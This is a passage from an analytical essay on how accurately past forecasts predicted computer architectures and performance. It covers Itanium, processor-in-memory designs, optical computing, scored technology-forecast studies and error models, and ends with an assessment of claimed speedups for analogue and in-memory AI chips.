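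All of this physics was already known. *Did the industry predict these problems and their consequences?*, a forum post that reviews the old roadmaps, found the leakage problem in the 1974 paper by Robert Dennard and colleagues that gave the scaling rule its name. In a 1995 paper, Dennard and colleagues predicted that leakage would stay manageable until 2004, which was very accurate. The 2001 roadmap also discussed leakage and didn't simply extend the old trend. In the talk *ITRS-2001 Overview*, Kahng (2002), chair of the roadmap's design group, warned that clock speeds would no longer double with each generation and that designers were running out of ways to trade power for speed. Until 2007, however, the roadmap did not list the limit on total power among its reasons for slower growth.

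In the roadmap's defence, its numbers were targets as well as predictions, and it marked many of them as having no known solution. Kahng listed the tension between "requirement" and "prediction" among the project's difficulties. Dennard told the forum post's author in reply that he could not say how much had been wishful thinking, and that betting against Moore's law had often been "a losing game". Some readers nevertheless treated the targets as a forecast. *Microprocessor Clock Speed, Hz, Logarithmic*, a chart in Ray Kurzweil's work on the future of AI, cites the roadmap's 2002 update for its 2001 to 2016 data.

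The same roadmap was much better at predicting design. Its chapter on products, *System Drivers* (2001), predicted processors with several cores, and "helper engines" that would do particular jobs more efficiently than a general-purpose core. Ordinary PCs had two cores by 2005, and phones and laptops now have special circuits for graphics, video and AI. The chapter was partly describing companies' existing plans, since it cites "recent and planned" products among its reasons. It also predicted that the number of cores would double with every generation. Doubling from two would have produced 64 by about 2016, when a typical desktop processor had four.

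Here the design forecast was right and the performance forecast was wrong, the reverse of what Muehlhauser and Salamon's approach would lead us to expect. But clock speed is a narrow measure of performance. Computation per dollar kept rising after 2004 because manufacturers used the extra transistors for more cores and GPUs.

### Itanium and the chip it was supposed to replace

Itanium, which Intel developed with Hewlett-Packard and released in 2001, was a stored-program machine. Its compiler, the software that translates a program into instructions, had to work out in advance which instructions could run at the same time and group them together. An out-of-order processor works this out while the program is running. Itanium's general approach is called VLIW, for "very long instruction word".

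In 2000, the market research firm IDC predicted Itanium server sales of $28 billion for 2004, as The Register (2004) reported. This was more than half of worldwide server spending in 2000, which Gartner Dataquest (2001) put at $53.8 billion. Actual sales were $1.4 billion, 95% less than predicted. IDC later forecast $8.7 billion for 2007, cut this to $7.5 billion, and in a later report forecast about $6.6 billion for 2009. Intel shipped the last Itanium chips in 2021.

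Itanium ran existing PC software slowly. Compilers also can't know in advance how long each memory access will take, so programs often had to wait. In 2003 Intel's competitor AMD released the Opteron, which extended the existing x86 design to 64 bits and ran old programs at full speed. In the second quarter of 2004, manufacturers shipped about 60,000 Opteron servers and 5,665 Itanium servers, according to The Register's *Itanium sales fall $13.4bn shy of $14bn forecast* (2004).

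VLIW itself did better in signal processors, which handle sound, video and radio. Several chip designers pointed out this success at a panel transcribed in *Microprocessor Hits and Misses* (Halfhill, 2008). Signal processors repeat short, regular calculations, so a compiler can predict what they will do. Neural networks are regular in the same way, and Google has used VLIW instructions in its TPUs since the second generation.

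The x86 design itself began as a stopgap. Patterson told the panel that in the 1970s Intel's co-founder Gordon Moore realised that the company's next instruction set, the list of operations that programs can use, would probably last indefinitely. Moore hired a strong team to design an ambitious one, the 432. When it fell behind schedule, Intel needed something to sell in the meantime and gave itself 52 weeks to get 1,000 chips onto distributors' shelves. Engineers specified the x86 instruction set in about three weeks, and IBM then chose the chip for its personal computer. Moore was right that one instruction set would last but backed the wrong one, as Arthur's model of lock-in predicts for such forecasts.

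### Merging the processor with its memory

Patterson predicted in "Microprocessors in 2020" (Scientific American, September 1995) that the processor and main memory would merge into one chip, which would have removed most of the von Neumann bottleneck. Gokhale, Holmes and Iobst (1995) had built a prototype along similar lines, with simple processors inside its memory chips. They planned to put such chips into the Cray-3 supercomputer, but the Cray-3's manufacturer collapsed in 1995.

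In 2020 nearly all computers still had memory and processors on separate chips. Memory and processor factories use different processes, and each kind of chip is cheaper to make on its own. Memory chips could also use inexpensive packages, because they gave off only about a watt of heat. Separate chips let a manufacturer offer the same processor with different amounts of memory, which mattered when servers needed anywhere from 32 to 256 memory chips. The memory industry, which sold standard parts to everyone, was already a $37 billion business in 1995, nearly twice the size of the microprocessor industry.

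Patterson's group at Berkeley built a chip that merged processor and memory. Kozyrakis and Patterson (1998) predicted that personal mobile computing would do much to drive technology in the following decade, and proposed a merged design for it. The iPhone appeared in 2007, so they were right about the market, but phones still use separate memory chips, often stacked on top of the processor. In their 2026 paper, Patterson and Ma prefer a separate processor beside the memory for AI data centres.

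The 1995 article also predicted that one computer in 2020 would be as powerful as all those in Silicon Valley in 1995. It assumed that speed would keep doubling every 18 months, which gives a gain of about 100,000 times over 25 years. A fast PC processor in 1995 had a peak of around 200 million floating-point operations a second, so a 2020 processor would need about 20 trillion to match the forecast. A good desktop processor in 2020 reached only one or two trillion, but the best graphics card for the same computer reached about 35 trillion. Patterson's performance forecast came true, but through graphics chips, which in 1995 were only starting to appear in PCs and were used to draw pictures.

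Some AI chips have since moved closer to the merged design. Cerebras and Groq put large amounts of fast working memory among their chips' arithmetic units. This is a different type of memory from the main memory Patterson had in mind. It takes up much more space per bit and holds far less data.

### Optical computers

In January 1990, Bell Laboratories demonstrated a small digital processor that used light instead of electric current, and journalists anticipated computers many times faster than electronic ones. No general-purpose optical computer has reached the market since.

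Beams of light normally pass through each other without effect, so one can switch another only through a material, and this usually takes more energy than switching a transistor. Optical components also can't be much smaller than the wavelength of light, which is about a thousandth of a millimetre in most such devices. By 2001 the key part of a transistor was already 15 times smaller than that. An optical machine also has to convert its data to and from electrical form wherever it connects to ordinary memory.

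The same weak interaction makes light excellent for communication, since signals in a fibre barely disturb each other. Light took over long-distance links first and then connections within data centres. Cray's 1995 T90 supercomputer used it to deliver the clock signal to its processors. Newer optical chips are meant to compute only the weighted sums in neural networks, not to be general-purpose computers. Peake lists them among the designs now in serious development, but not among those with large deployments.

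Some forecasts about light and other alternatives to digital electronics are too far in the future to evaluate yet. Scientific American's *Computing in 2165* (2013) asked several computing pioneers about the next 150 years. Hillis thought future computers might not be electronic. The historian George Dyson predicted that most important computation would be analogue, though he also guaranteed that any prediction would be wrong.

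### Forecasts that came true

In 2018, Hennessy and Patterson predicted that many new computer architectures would appear within ten years, which they called "a Cambrian explosion." The forecast came true early, since Peake counts dozens in serious development by 2026, and several kinds have sold in large numbers. It was also fairly safe, because Google's first TPU had already been running for three years, and Hennessy and Patterson didn't say which designs would succeed. All the successful ones so far are stored-program machines in the broad sense.

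The same two had been right to predict the opposite in 1990. In a passage quoted in *The Impact of Memory and Architecture on Computer Performance*, they rejected claims that the days of the traditional computer were numbered, arguing that it was improving faster than ever. By 2018 CPUs were improving much more slowly, so the same reasoning led them to the opposite forecast. They also estimated in 1990 that a machine able to do a trillion operations a second would need about 5,000 processors and cost about $100 million. The IBM system that reached that speed in 1999 had 5,832 processors and cost $110 million.

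Participants at a 1994 workshop in Pasadena concluded that engineers could build a computer capable of 10¹⁵ operations a second by 2013, and that it should not need a new architectural paradigm (CESDIS, *The Proceedings of The Petaflops Frontier Workshop*, 1995). IBM's Roadrunner reached that speed in 2008, using ordinary processors with accelerators attached. Cray's Jaguar reached it later that year using only ordinary processors.

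Forecasters could also do well by ignoring predictions of a new architecture. In 1995 the journalist Peter Coffee extended the recent trend of Intel's PC processors by ten years and predicted an 870 MHz chip for $790. Coffee (2006), in *Dont Sell Tech Growth Short*, recalled that this had seemed daring, because many people thought the x86 design was too complicated to keep improving and might have to give way to a fundamentally different one. In 2006 he could buy a 2 GHz chip with two cores for $320. Coffee wrote that its price-performance was almost 12 times better than his forecast, but the other numbers in the article imply a factor of about six. The x86 design was still dominant, as he had assumed.

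### Sorting the cases

The table sorts the main cases by what happened to the design.

| Outcome for the design | Forecast | What happened | Performance or sales |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong design | Fifth Generation logic machines (1982, for 1992) | Prototypes only | Speed near the bottom of the target |
| Wrong design | Kendall Square's machine as a blueprint (Bell, 1992) | No commercial successors | No number given |
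| Wrong design | Processor and main memory on one chip (Patterson, 1995, for 2020) | Still separate chips | About right, thanks to GPUs |
| Right design, wrong time | Illiac IV (1966) | GPUs use a similar principle | At least 17 times too slow |
| Right design, wrong time | Massively parallel supercomputers (Hillis, 1989, for 1995) | Dominant by about 2005 | Lost the bet |
| Right design, unforeseen use | Dataflow machines (1970s and 1980s) | The principle works inside ordinary processors | No clear forecast |
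| Right design, unforeseen use | Itanium (IDC, 2000, for 2004) | VLIW lives on in signal processors and AI chips | Sales 95% below forecast |
| Right design, unforeseen use | Optical computers (about 1990) | Light carries data but rarely calculates | Far below expectations |
| Correct | Thousands of connected computers (Bell, 1989, for 1995) | Correct | Four years late |
| Correct | No new paradigm for 10¹⁵ operations a second (1994, for 2013) | Correct | Five years early |
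| Correct | Several cores and helper engines (ITRS, 2001) | Correct | Clock speeds seven times too high by 2016 |
| Correct | Many new specialised designs (Hennessy and Patterson, 2018, for 2028) | Correct by 2026 | No number given |

The correct design forecasts described either an existing kind of machine continuing in use or a change that companies had already started to make. Forecasts that one particular unproven design would soon win were mostly wrong. Performance forecasts were also wrong, sometimes badly, but most of the large errors were in measures tied to one design, such as the speed of the Illiac IV or sales of Itanium. Forecasts of the best available machine's performance, whatever its design, were usually off by only a few years. This favours Muehlhauser and Salamon's view, as long as "performance" means something that several designs could deliver.

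Sorting these forecasts is partly a matter of judgement. Someone could classify Itanium as "wrong design" instead, since IDC was predicting sales of a particular chip, not the survival of an idea. The categories are also biased in favour of failed forecasts, because a design classified as wrong today can be reclassified as right at the wrong time if anyone revives it later, and that change can't be reversed. Only a forecast with a date and a measure, like the Bell–Hillis bet, can clearly fail.

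A dozen famous cases are also not a random sample, so the share of successes among them doesn't show how often such forecasts succeed. People write histories and newspaper articles about expensive failures, but not about correct predictions that next year's computer would resemble this year's, and most people who expected this never wrote it down. People also forget small failures. While preparing for the 2008 panel, Patterson looked through 20 years of conference programmes and found processors he had forgotten, including one from Motorola and one from AMD.

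## How accurate long-range technology forecasts have been

Several researchers have scored every checkable forecast in a book or set of documents, rather than relying on famous cases.

The best-known list of long-range technology forecasts is in *The Year 2000* (1967), where the futurists Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener named 100 innovations they thought very likely by the end of the century. *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?* (Albright, 2002) reports how a panel of experts rated them. The US Department of Defense later commissioned a much larger study, which Carie Mullins wrote up in 2012 and New Space Economy's *BryceTech Forecasting Retrospective Analysis and What It Says About Predicting Technology* (2026) summarises. *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon* (Kott and Perconti, 2018) scores forecasts of land warfare from five authors,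 including a novelist.

Ray Kurzweil's book *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999) made predictions for 2009 and 2019. Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2014), in *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions*, recruited volunteers to judge the first set. Other volunteers later judged the second, with results reported in Slashdot's *How Accurate Were Ray Kurzweil's Predictions for 2019?*

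| Study | Forecasts | Years ahead | Scoring rule | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Albright | 100, from 1967 | Up to 33 | Correct if eight experts' average rating was 2 or lower on a scale from 1 (best) to 5 | About 45% correct; about 80% in computing and communication |
| Mullins | 1,055 checked, from 300 documents | Short to long | Whether the event happened, and how close to the predicted date | Six of eight forecasting methods beat guessing; numerical trends did best |
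| Kott and Perconti | 81, from 1991–2000 | 20–30 | Ten Army scientists gave 0 for false, 1 for true or something between | Average of 0.76 |
| Armstrong and colleagues | 172 statements, from 1999 | 10, plus two years' grace | Nine volunteers chose from five grades | 42% of ratings "true" or "weakly true" |
| Kurzweil's 2019 set | 105 statements, from 1999 | 20 | 34 volunteers chose from five grades | 24% "true" or "weakly true" |

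### How strict the scorers were

These percentages are not comparable because the scorers defined success differently. Kott and Perconti counted a forecast as successful if, by 2020, someone in any technologically developed country had a fully tested system, offered one for sale or used one experimentally. Armies didn't need to have adopted the system widely, and it could have appeared 15 years early.

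Kott and Perconti contrast their 76% with the results of a 2013 study by Fye and colleagues, who counted a forecast as correct only if the event happened within 30% of the forecast's horizon of the predicted year. Under that rule, a forecast made in 2000 for 2020 passes only if the event happens from 2014 to 2026. About 38% of forecasts up to ten years ahead passed, but only 14% of those for 11 years or more. Some of the gap between 14% and 76% must come from the rule rather than the forecasters' skill.

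The measured accuracy of Kurzweil's predictions for 2009 depends greatly on who scores them. Reviews that Kurzweil commissioned found 102 of 108 correct, or 127 of 147, while the nine volunteers gave a favourable verdict only 42% of the time. The totals of 108, 147 and 172 also differ because people divided the predictions differently. A commenter on the results in *Assessing Kurzweil* said that scorers may disagree about whether "X is Y" means that X is always, usually or occasionally Y. The volunteers' instructions, reproduced in *Assessing Kurzweil*, were not to give ambiguous statements the benefit of the doubt, but also not to mark down trivial ones. The instructions included "Computers will get faster" as an example of a true prediction.

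Other scorers have been much harsher. Luu, in *Futurist predictions*, gives the physicist Michio Kaku a score of 3%. According to Linch (2022), in *[Linkpost] Dan Luu*, Luu argues that futurists' record is quite bad overall, contrary to a more favourable assessment by the research group Arb, which had scored predictions by the science fiction writers Asimov, Clarke and Heinlein. Most of those predictions had no clear date, which makes them hard to mark wrong, and Cold Takes explains that Arb generally assigned them an average horizon.

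Muehlhauser (2016), in *Evaluation of some technology forecasts from "The Year 2000"*, notes that nobody asked other experts in 1967 how likely Kahn and Wiener's innovations were, so we can't tell whether a score of 45% was impressive. It was far below what Kahn and Wiener expected. They wrote that they would probably agree with 90 to 95% of the forecasts. They also gave a second list of "less likely" innovations even odds, give or take a factor of five. That is a range of 17% to 83%, so they must have thought the first 100 were more than 83% likely.

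### Muehlhauser's comparison of performance and design

In another 2016 study, for the Open Philanthropy Project's work on AI risk, Muehlhauser wrote that it is probably easier to predict how much computation a given sum will buy in 20 years than which architecture will supply it. This comparison is central to the debate about von Neumann machines. He reasoned that people have stronger incentives to produce a capability than to produce it in one particular way. The owner of a data centre will pay for cheaper computation whatever the design, so if one design stops improving, investment shifts to another.

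This argument is plausible, but none of the scored studies tests it. A proper test would compare performance forecasts and design forecasts made at the same time, for the same date, by similar people. Mullins's result comes closest, since forecasts from numerical trends beat those from opinion. New Space Economy adds that experts were best at predicting whether something would happen, while trends were best for predicting when. But forecasters can extrapolate only quantities, and a design such as the dataflow machine isn't one, so Mullins's comparison can't show whether trend forecasts did better because the method was better or because their subjects were easier to predict.

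The lists give mixed support to the idea that capabilities are easier to forecast than designs or methods. One of Kahn and Wiener's four best-rated forecasts was cheap, high-capacity communication, "perhaps using satellites, lasers, and light pipes", which was firm about the capability and cautious about the design. One of the four worst was the use of nuclear explosives for mining and power, which is a method. But another of the best was direct broadcasting from satellites to homes, which specifies a design. The other three worst forecasts were of capabilities: effective missile defence, and human hibernation for short and for long periods. There was an incentive to produce these, but nobody knew how.

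Kott and Perconti's results fit Muehlhauser's claim a little better. Forecasts about collecting and processing information averaged 0.87, and those about weapons, protection and vehicles averaged 0.65. The difference is unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.004, or 0.035 if half-true forecasts count as failures). The information forecasts mostly describe what a system would do, such as show a commander every enemy vehicle on a screen. The physical ones more often name a mechanism, such as hydrogen fuel cells or electromagnetic guns. Part of the gap could therefore exist because capabilities are easier to forecast than designs, though information technology was also improving much faster than tanks.

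Any test would also need a way to compare two kinds of error. A design forecast is usually right or wrong, while a performance forecast is off by some factor, so someone has to decide how large a factor is acceptable. Almost all performance forecasts will fail if they must be within 10%, and almost all design forecasts will succeed if "some stored-program machine" is specific enough to count. Knowing how large the error in a performance forecast normally is helps in choosing the acceptable factor.

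### How forecast error grows with time

In *How predictable is technological progress?*, Farmer and Lafond (2015) model the natural logarithm of a technology's cost as changing each year by an average amount, the trend, plus a random shock with standard deviation K. The shocks are permanent, so if the cost falls unusually far one year, the next year's change starts from that lower cost.

A forecaster estimates the trend from the last m yearly changes and extends it τ years ahead. The variance of the error in the logarithm is then about

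K² × (τ + τ²/m)

The first term in the brackets comes from future shocks, which accumulate. The second comes from estimating the trend from limited data. A small error in the slope causes a larger forecast error the further one extends the trend, but having more years of data makes the slope estimate more accurate.

Farmer and Lafond tested the formula on 53 technologies, from transistors to beer. They put themselves at each possible date in the past, made a forecast from only the previous five changes, and compared it with what happened. This produced 6,391 forecasts up to 20 years ahead. Errors grew with the horizon as the formula predicts, but the average squared error was about twice as large, because good years tend to follow good years and bad years tend to follow bad. A parameter θ for this effect gives a corrected variance:

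K² × [(1 + 2θ(m − 1)/m + θ²)(τ + τ²/m) − 2θ] / (1 + θ²)

A value of 0.63 for θ matched the errors well.

For transistors, K is 0.24 and the series has 37 yearly changes. At five years the variance is 0.56, so the standard deviation is 0.75. A 95% band extends 1.96 standard deviations, or 1.47, each way. Since e^1.47 is about 4.3, the actual cost should be within a factor of 4.3 of the forecast. At 20 years the same calculation gives a factor of 35. The table compares transistors with DRAM, the ordinary type of memory chip, whose costs have been more erratic (K is 0.38).

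| Technology and horizon | Expected fall in cost | 95% band for the fall |
|---|---|---|
| Transistors, 5 years | 12-fold | 2.8- to 53-fold |
| Transistors, 20 years | 22,000-fold | 630- to 770,000-fold |
| DRAM, 5 years | 9.5-fold | From a slight rise in cost to a 98-fold fall |
| DRAM, 20 years | 8,100-fold | 29- to 2.3-million-fold |

A 20-year forecast of transistor cost has only about a 30% chance of being within a factor of two of the actual cost, and an 80% chance of being within a factor of ten, so performance is predictable only in a loose sense.

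The same errors look smaller when measured in years. Transistor costs fell by about 39% a year, so a factor of 35 is about seven years of progress, and a factor of 4.3 is about three. Under Fye and colleagues' rule, a 20-year forecast passes if it is off by no more than six years. By this model, a forecast of when transistors would reach a given price would usually pass, whereas 86% of long-range forecasts failed. That is some evidence for Muehlhauser's claim, although the forecasts that failed weren't all about design, and transistors are one of the most successful technologies in history.

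Farmer and Lafond also left out 13 technologies that had shown no clear improvement, including nuclear power, whose cost had risen. This omission makes trends look more dependable than they would to someone choosing technologies in advance. Beyond about 11 years, progress tended to be slightly slower than forecast. The bands apply to the cost of a transistor, not the cost of useful computation.

*How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) tested whether adding data on how many units manufacturers had produced would narrow the bands, and found only a slight improvement. When the simple trend was far off, the forecast based on production was usually off in the same direction.

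### Why a trend can outlast the designs behind it

A single design tends to improve slowly at first, then quickly, then slowly again as it approaches its limits. Kott (2019), in *The Future of War Technology Whispers to Us From the Past*, argues that a steady long-term trend consists of several S-shaped curves like this, each starting to climb as the previous one levels off. His example is the number of calculations per second that $1,000 buys, which rose fairly smoothly from 1900 to the early 2000s as vacuum tubes and then transistors replaced mechanical calculators. On this view, new designs continue the trend, which would end without them.

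Armstrong and colleagues reach a similar conclusion by asking whether Moore's law would still have held if history had gone differently. They find it hard to think of a plausible change that would have broken it, provided technological civilisation survived, and note that it has already outlasted changes of technology. Their example, the move "from transistors to GPUs", is imprecise because GPUs are made of transistors. The move was a change of architecture, which makes it more relevant to predicting machine architectures than to their own question.

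Farmer and Lafond's model shows why the best available price can be easier to forecast than the winning design. They use it to calculate the chance that one technology will become cheaper than another. If two chip designs cost the same today and have the trend and volatility of transistors but independent shocks, each has a 50% chance of being cheaper after 20 years, and their prices will typically differ by more than a factor of five.

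However, the price of whichever design is cheaper is less uncertain than the price of either one alone. The top of the 95% band is about 1,200 times the bottom for a single design, but about 350 times for the cheaper of the two. This reduction in uncertainty is smaller for real designs, which share factories and suppliers and therefore some of the same shocks, and it grows with more than two designs.

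One reason for caution is that people choose the measure after seeing which one gave a smooth line. Calculations per dollar kept rising when clock speeds stopped, so forecasters now chart calculations per dollar instead of clock speeds. Another is that even the smooth line has changed slope. Farmer and Lafond cite evidence that computing has improved faster than exponentially over long periods, so a constant rate may be a reasonable approximation only for 50 years or less.

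For a computing trend to continue, a new design also has to arrive in time. Demand for computation can keep engineers looking for a successor, but it can't guarantee that one exists. The National Research Council's *Persistent Forecasting of Disruptive Technologies* (2010) warns that extrapolation becomes unreliable when the forces behind a trend change substantially.

### Why computing scored well when predicted designs failed

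The 80% score for computing and communication seems hard to reconcile with the history of logic machines, optical computers and merged memory chips. The sample is small. *What Can Past Technology Forecasts Tell Us About the Future?* divides 100 forecasts among nine fields, an average of 11 each, so changing two verdicts in a typical field would move its score by 18 points. But Kott and Perconti found a similar advantage for information technology, and Mullins found one for computers and robotics, so the pattern is probably real.

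A better explanation is that the forecasts were mostly about how computers would be used, not how they would be built. "Pervasive business use of computers" was among Kahn and Wiener's best, and it would have come true with almost any kind of computer. Kott and Perconti's list includes "Computers will be widely used on the battlefield", and none of its forecasts about command and control mentions a type of processor. Albright attributes the high score to trends of rising capability and falling cost that were already visible in 1967, which made it safe to predict that people would use computers for more things.

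Correct forecasts of how computers would be used are only indirect evidence that their performance can be forecast. Businesses would probably have adopted computers everywhere whether computation became a thousand or a million times cheaper, so a forecaster could get the use right while being wrong about the price by a factor of a thousand.

Kurzweil made both numerical and design forecasts in the same book, but the published percentages combine them with predictions about virtual reality, education and politics. A few individual items are still informative. He predicted that three-dimensional lattices of nanotubes would be a common form of computing circuit by 2019, but nanotube processors were still laboratory demonstrations then. He also predicted that electronic memory would have fully replaced rotating disks. Volunteers disagreed about this more than about almost any other item, perhaps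 because disks had disappeared from phones and many laptops but not from data centres. His prediction that most computation would go to massively parallel neural networks and genetic algorithms was premature in 2019, but the part about neural networks looks much more accurate now.

His performance forecast failed too. Future and Cosmos' *Kurzweil's Bad Predictions About 2019* (2019), a hostile blog post, compares his figure of 20 million billion calculations a second for about $6,000 with an expensive Apple desktop computer and finds it about 1,000 times too high. The desktop was a poor choice, because five of the best consumer graphics cards of 2019 would have cost about $6,000 and reached roughly 70 trillion 32-bit operations a second, or more than 500 trillion at 16 bits. Against those speeds, the forecast was about 300 times too high at 32 bits and 40 times at 16 bits, not counting the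 cost of a computer to put the cards in. Even the smaller error is slightly outside the 20-year band for transistors, so this case gives little sign that performance was the easier thing to predict.

Scored lists also leave out the most common error in predicting designs, which is failing to think of the one that wins. Kott and Perconti acknowledge that they didn't count new technologies that no one on their list had predicted. A 1995 forecast that computers would recognise faces by 2020 would get full marks even if it didn't mention that they would do it on chips designed for video games.

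## Laboratory measurements of alternative machines

Several designs that might replace the GPU already exist as prototypes, and their developers report gains of 50, 70 or nearly 500 times over an Nvidia chip. These figures depend heavily on which chip the developers chose for comparison, what they ran on it, and which parts of the machine they counted.

### How to check a claimed gain

Six questions are worth asking about any such number:

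- How old is the baseline? Nvidia launched the A100, still a common choice, in 2020, and has brought out three newer generations since.
- Did both machines do the same task, with the same accuracy?
- Does the number cover the whole machine or only its core? IBM's speech-recognition chip in *An analog-AI chip for energy-efficient speech recognition and transcription*, for example, had no digital cores or working memory, which a product would need.
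- Does it include conversion between analogue and digital signals? Leroux, Manea and colleagues (2025), in *Analog in-memory computing attention mechanism for fast and energy-efficient large language models*, warn that converters take so much power and space that they often undo the advantage of analogue computing.
- Was it training or inference? Analogue hardware suits inference, where the weights stay fixed. Training changes them constantly, so small errors and drifting devices do more harm, and *Hardware Acceleration for Neural Networks* (2025) calls broad use of analogue training an open problem.
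- How large was the model? According to *Robust Heterogeneous Analog-Digital Computing for Mixture-of-Experts Models with Theoretical Generalization Guarantees* (2026), earlier studies of large language models on analogue in-memory hardware used only 1 to 3 billion weights.

The difference between core and system is easy to calculate. If a fraction p of a system's energy goes on one operation, and a new device makes that operation k times cheaper, the whole system improves by

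1 / ((1 − p) + p/k)

This is Amdahl's rule with energy in place of time. Suppose matrix multiplication takes 60% of a system's energy, and a new device does it with one-hundredth as much. The system then uses 0.4 + 0.006, or 0.406, of its original energy, an improvement of about 2.5 times. Cutting the multiplication's energy to zero would give almost the same result. If the device also needs converters that use a tenth as much energy as the old multiplication did, the gain drops to about 2.1 times. A tenfold gain is impossible unless the device takes over more than 90% of the system's energy use.

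### In-memory computing

As described earlier, an in-memory chip stores weights as conductances, applies the inputs as voltages and adds up the resulting currents along each column. Here is a grid of four devices, with their conductances in microsiemens:

| | Column 1 | Column 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Row 1, at 0.2 volts | 3 | 1 |
| Row 2, at 0.1 volts | 2 | 4 |

Column 1 collects 0.2 × 3 + 0.1 × 2 = 0.8 microamps, and column 2 collects 0.2 × 1 + 0.1 × 4 = 0.6 microamps. These currents are the two weighted sums, and they appear at the same time. A grid with hundreds of rows and columns would also produce all its sums in one step.

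Weights are often negative, but conductances can't be. Narayanan, Vasilopoulos and colleagues (2026), in *3D-NAND-CIM*, represent negative weights by giving each weight four devices, on two rows and two columns, and subtracting one column's current from the other's. Their chip, from IBM and the memory maker Micron, joins a logic chip to 3D NAND flash, the layered memory used in phones and solid-state drives. Each device can have one of 16 conductances. To measure a column's current, the logic chip counts how many times the current fills a tiny capacitor.

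The layers let the chip store about 5 million weights per square millimetre, compared with fewer than 70,000 on IBM's earlier analogue chips. A model with 70 billion weights would need about a square metre of silicon at the older density and about 140 square centimetres, roughly the area of 17 large GPUs, at the new one. The chip works on one layer at a time and takes 360 nanoseconds for each, so with 48 layers it needs about 17 microseconds to use every weight once.

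Narayanan and colleagues tested the chip with an image-recognition network of 11 million weights. On small pictures with ten possible labels, the network was right 95.96% of the time on the chip and 96.39% in software. With 100 possible labels the gap was larger, with 76.57% on the chip and 79.8% in software. The chip did only the matrix multiplications, and ordinary software did the rest.

The chip's peak efficiency is 4.2 trillion operations per joule, with 8-bit inputs and a precision equivalent to 3-bit weights. This isn't much better than a GPU. Nvidia's H100 ordinarily reaches about 2.8 trillion. Katti and colleagues list it at 5.65 trillion, but that is the doubled rate Nvidia quotes for models in which certain weights are zero. They list HERMES, one of IBM's earlier analogue chips, at 9.76 trillion in its fast mode and 2.48 trillion in its more precise one.

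In-memory chips save energy mainly by not moving the weights. At its peak efficiency, the IBM and Micron chip uses about 0.5 picojoules (pJ) each time it multiplies by a weight and adds the product to a sum. Fetching a 4-bit weight from high-bandwidth memory takes about 14 pJ, nearly 30 times as much, at the 3.44 pJ per bit given earlier for HBM3e. But a GPU that serves 80 users at once fetches each weight once for all of them, which reduces the fetching energy to 0.17 pJ per use and largely removes the in-memory chip's advantage. In-memory chips therefore look most promising where a machine serves one user at a time, as in a phone or a robot.

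### Language models on noisy hardware

Analogue devices never hold exactly the conductance they were programmed to have. Zhou, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *ROMER*, measured such errors on a real in-memory chip and then simulated their effect on four language models. All four were mixture-of-experts models, in which a small network called a router sends each token to a few of many specialised sub-networks. Perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, rose by 1 to 9% with the errors of a chip at 25°C and by 8 to 25% at 80°C.

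Some abilities suffered more. DeepSeek-MoE answered 47.1% of difficult science questions correctly without noise, 41.5% with the cooler chip's noise and 36.8% with the hotter chip's. The noise had disturbed the router, which sent too many tokens to a few experts and almost none to others. Zhou and colleagues replaced the least used experts with second copies of the busiest ones, so that each pair's errors would partly average out, and corrected the router's scores. This raised accuracy to 45.0% with the cooler chip's noise and 43.2% with the hotter chip's, without retraining. How well the method works on other chips depends on how noisy they are. In another of the paper's tests, noise raised one model's perplexity from 12 to 58, far more than in the main results.

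A chip can store ordinary weights once and read them for years, but, as *Resistive Switching Random-Access Memory (RRAM)* explains, attention needs new values written into the grid as the model runs. Most memory that keeps its contents without power is too slow to write and wears out too quickly for attention.

Leroux and colleagues designed an attention circuit around "gain cells", which store each value as charge on a capacitor and are quick to rewrite. The circuit passes signals between its two grids as electrical pulses whose length encodes the value, so it needs no conventional converters between them. In simulation it matched the text quality of GPT-2, a small OpenAI model from 2019, after the researchers adapted the model to the hardware. It was up to 100 times faster than a GPU and used up to 10,000 times less energy according to the paper's abstract, or up to 100,000 times less according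 to its introduction.

The discrepancy hardly matters for a complete model, because either factor makes attention's energy use negligible. If attention took 30% of the model's energy, the whole system would improve by a factor of 1.4 in both cases. Each layer of the design attends to only about 1,000 previous tokens, whereas current models handle conversations at least a hundred times longer.

*A 14.08-to-135.69Token/s ReRAM-on-Logic Stacked Outlier-Free Large-Language-Model Accelerator* (2026) describes a less radical chip, a digital processor with resistive memory stacked directly on top. It ran a larger model, Meta's 7-billion-weight Llama 2, at 17.8 tokens a second, using 0.12 joules per token. Four of these chips together have only 32 MB of stacked memory, and the model takes up several gigabytes, so most of it still has to come from ordinary memory chips.

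### The Peking University chip

The gain of nearly 500 times comes from a chip that Peking University and the Chinese Academy of Sciences presented in *Science* in July 2026. It uses phase-change memristors, devices whose conductance depends on how much of a small piece of material is crystalline. The conductance drifts after programming, which is normally a nuisance, but this chip controls the drift and uses it in the calculation.

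*A sub–10-millisecond neural dynamical system based on phase-change memristors* (2026) describes a memristor machine that reconstructed the folded surface of a brain. The method starts with a simple shape and bends it in small steps. A neural network calculates the direction of each step, and the program then checks the error and adjusts the size of the next one. The paper reports that one iteration took 2.12 milliseconds, and gives a speedup of 3.8 to 36 times over other specialised hardware for such problems and 50 to 478 times over an Nvidia A100 GPU. Chik (2026), in *Chinese team's brain-mimicking chip 'up to 478 times faster than Nvidia GPU'*, reports that a whole reconstruction took less than half a second.

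The comparison with the A100 combines "hardware measurements and simulations", so nobody timed a complete machine doing the entire task. The A100 was also six years old. The task probably suits a GPU badly, because each step has to wait for the previous one and a GPU gets its speed mainly from doing thousands of things at once. Processing a long prompt with a language model would be a much harder test for the new chip.

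The title of Peking University's press release, *PKU-led research team develops world's first chip matching speed of human brain* (2026), is misleading because the chip quickly calculates the shape of a brain, which has nothing to do with thinking at a brain's speed. Its speed is still impressive for arrays that cover just 0.28 square millimetres and run at 50 million cycles a second. The result is good evidence for specialised medical hardware but weak evidence about AI in general.

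### IBM's NorthPole

NorthPole does its arithmetic digitally and uses no memory outside the chip. Each chip has 256 cores with 0.75 MB of memory each, and the weights stay in the cores while the model runs. When a model is too big for one chip, IBM gives each layer its own card or cards, and only a small set of numbers passes between cards.

*Breakthrough low-latency, high-energy-efficiency LLM inference performance using NorthPole* (Appuswamy, Debole and colleagues, 2024) compares a 3-billion-weight language model running on 16 NorthPole cards with the same model running on several Nvidia GPUs. The table gives some of the measurements.

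| Machine | Users at once | Milliseconds per token | Tokens per second per card | Tokens per joule |
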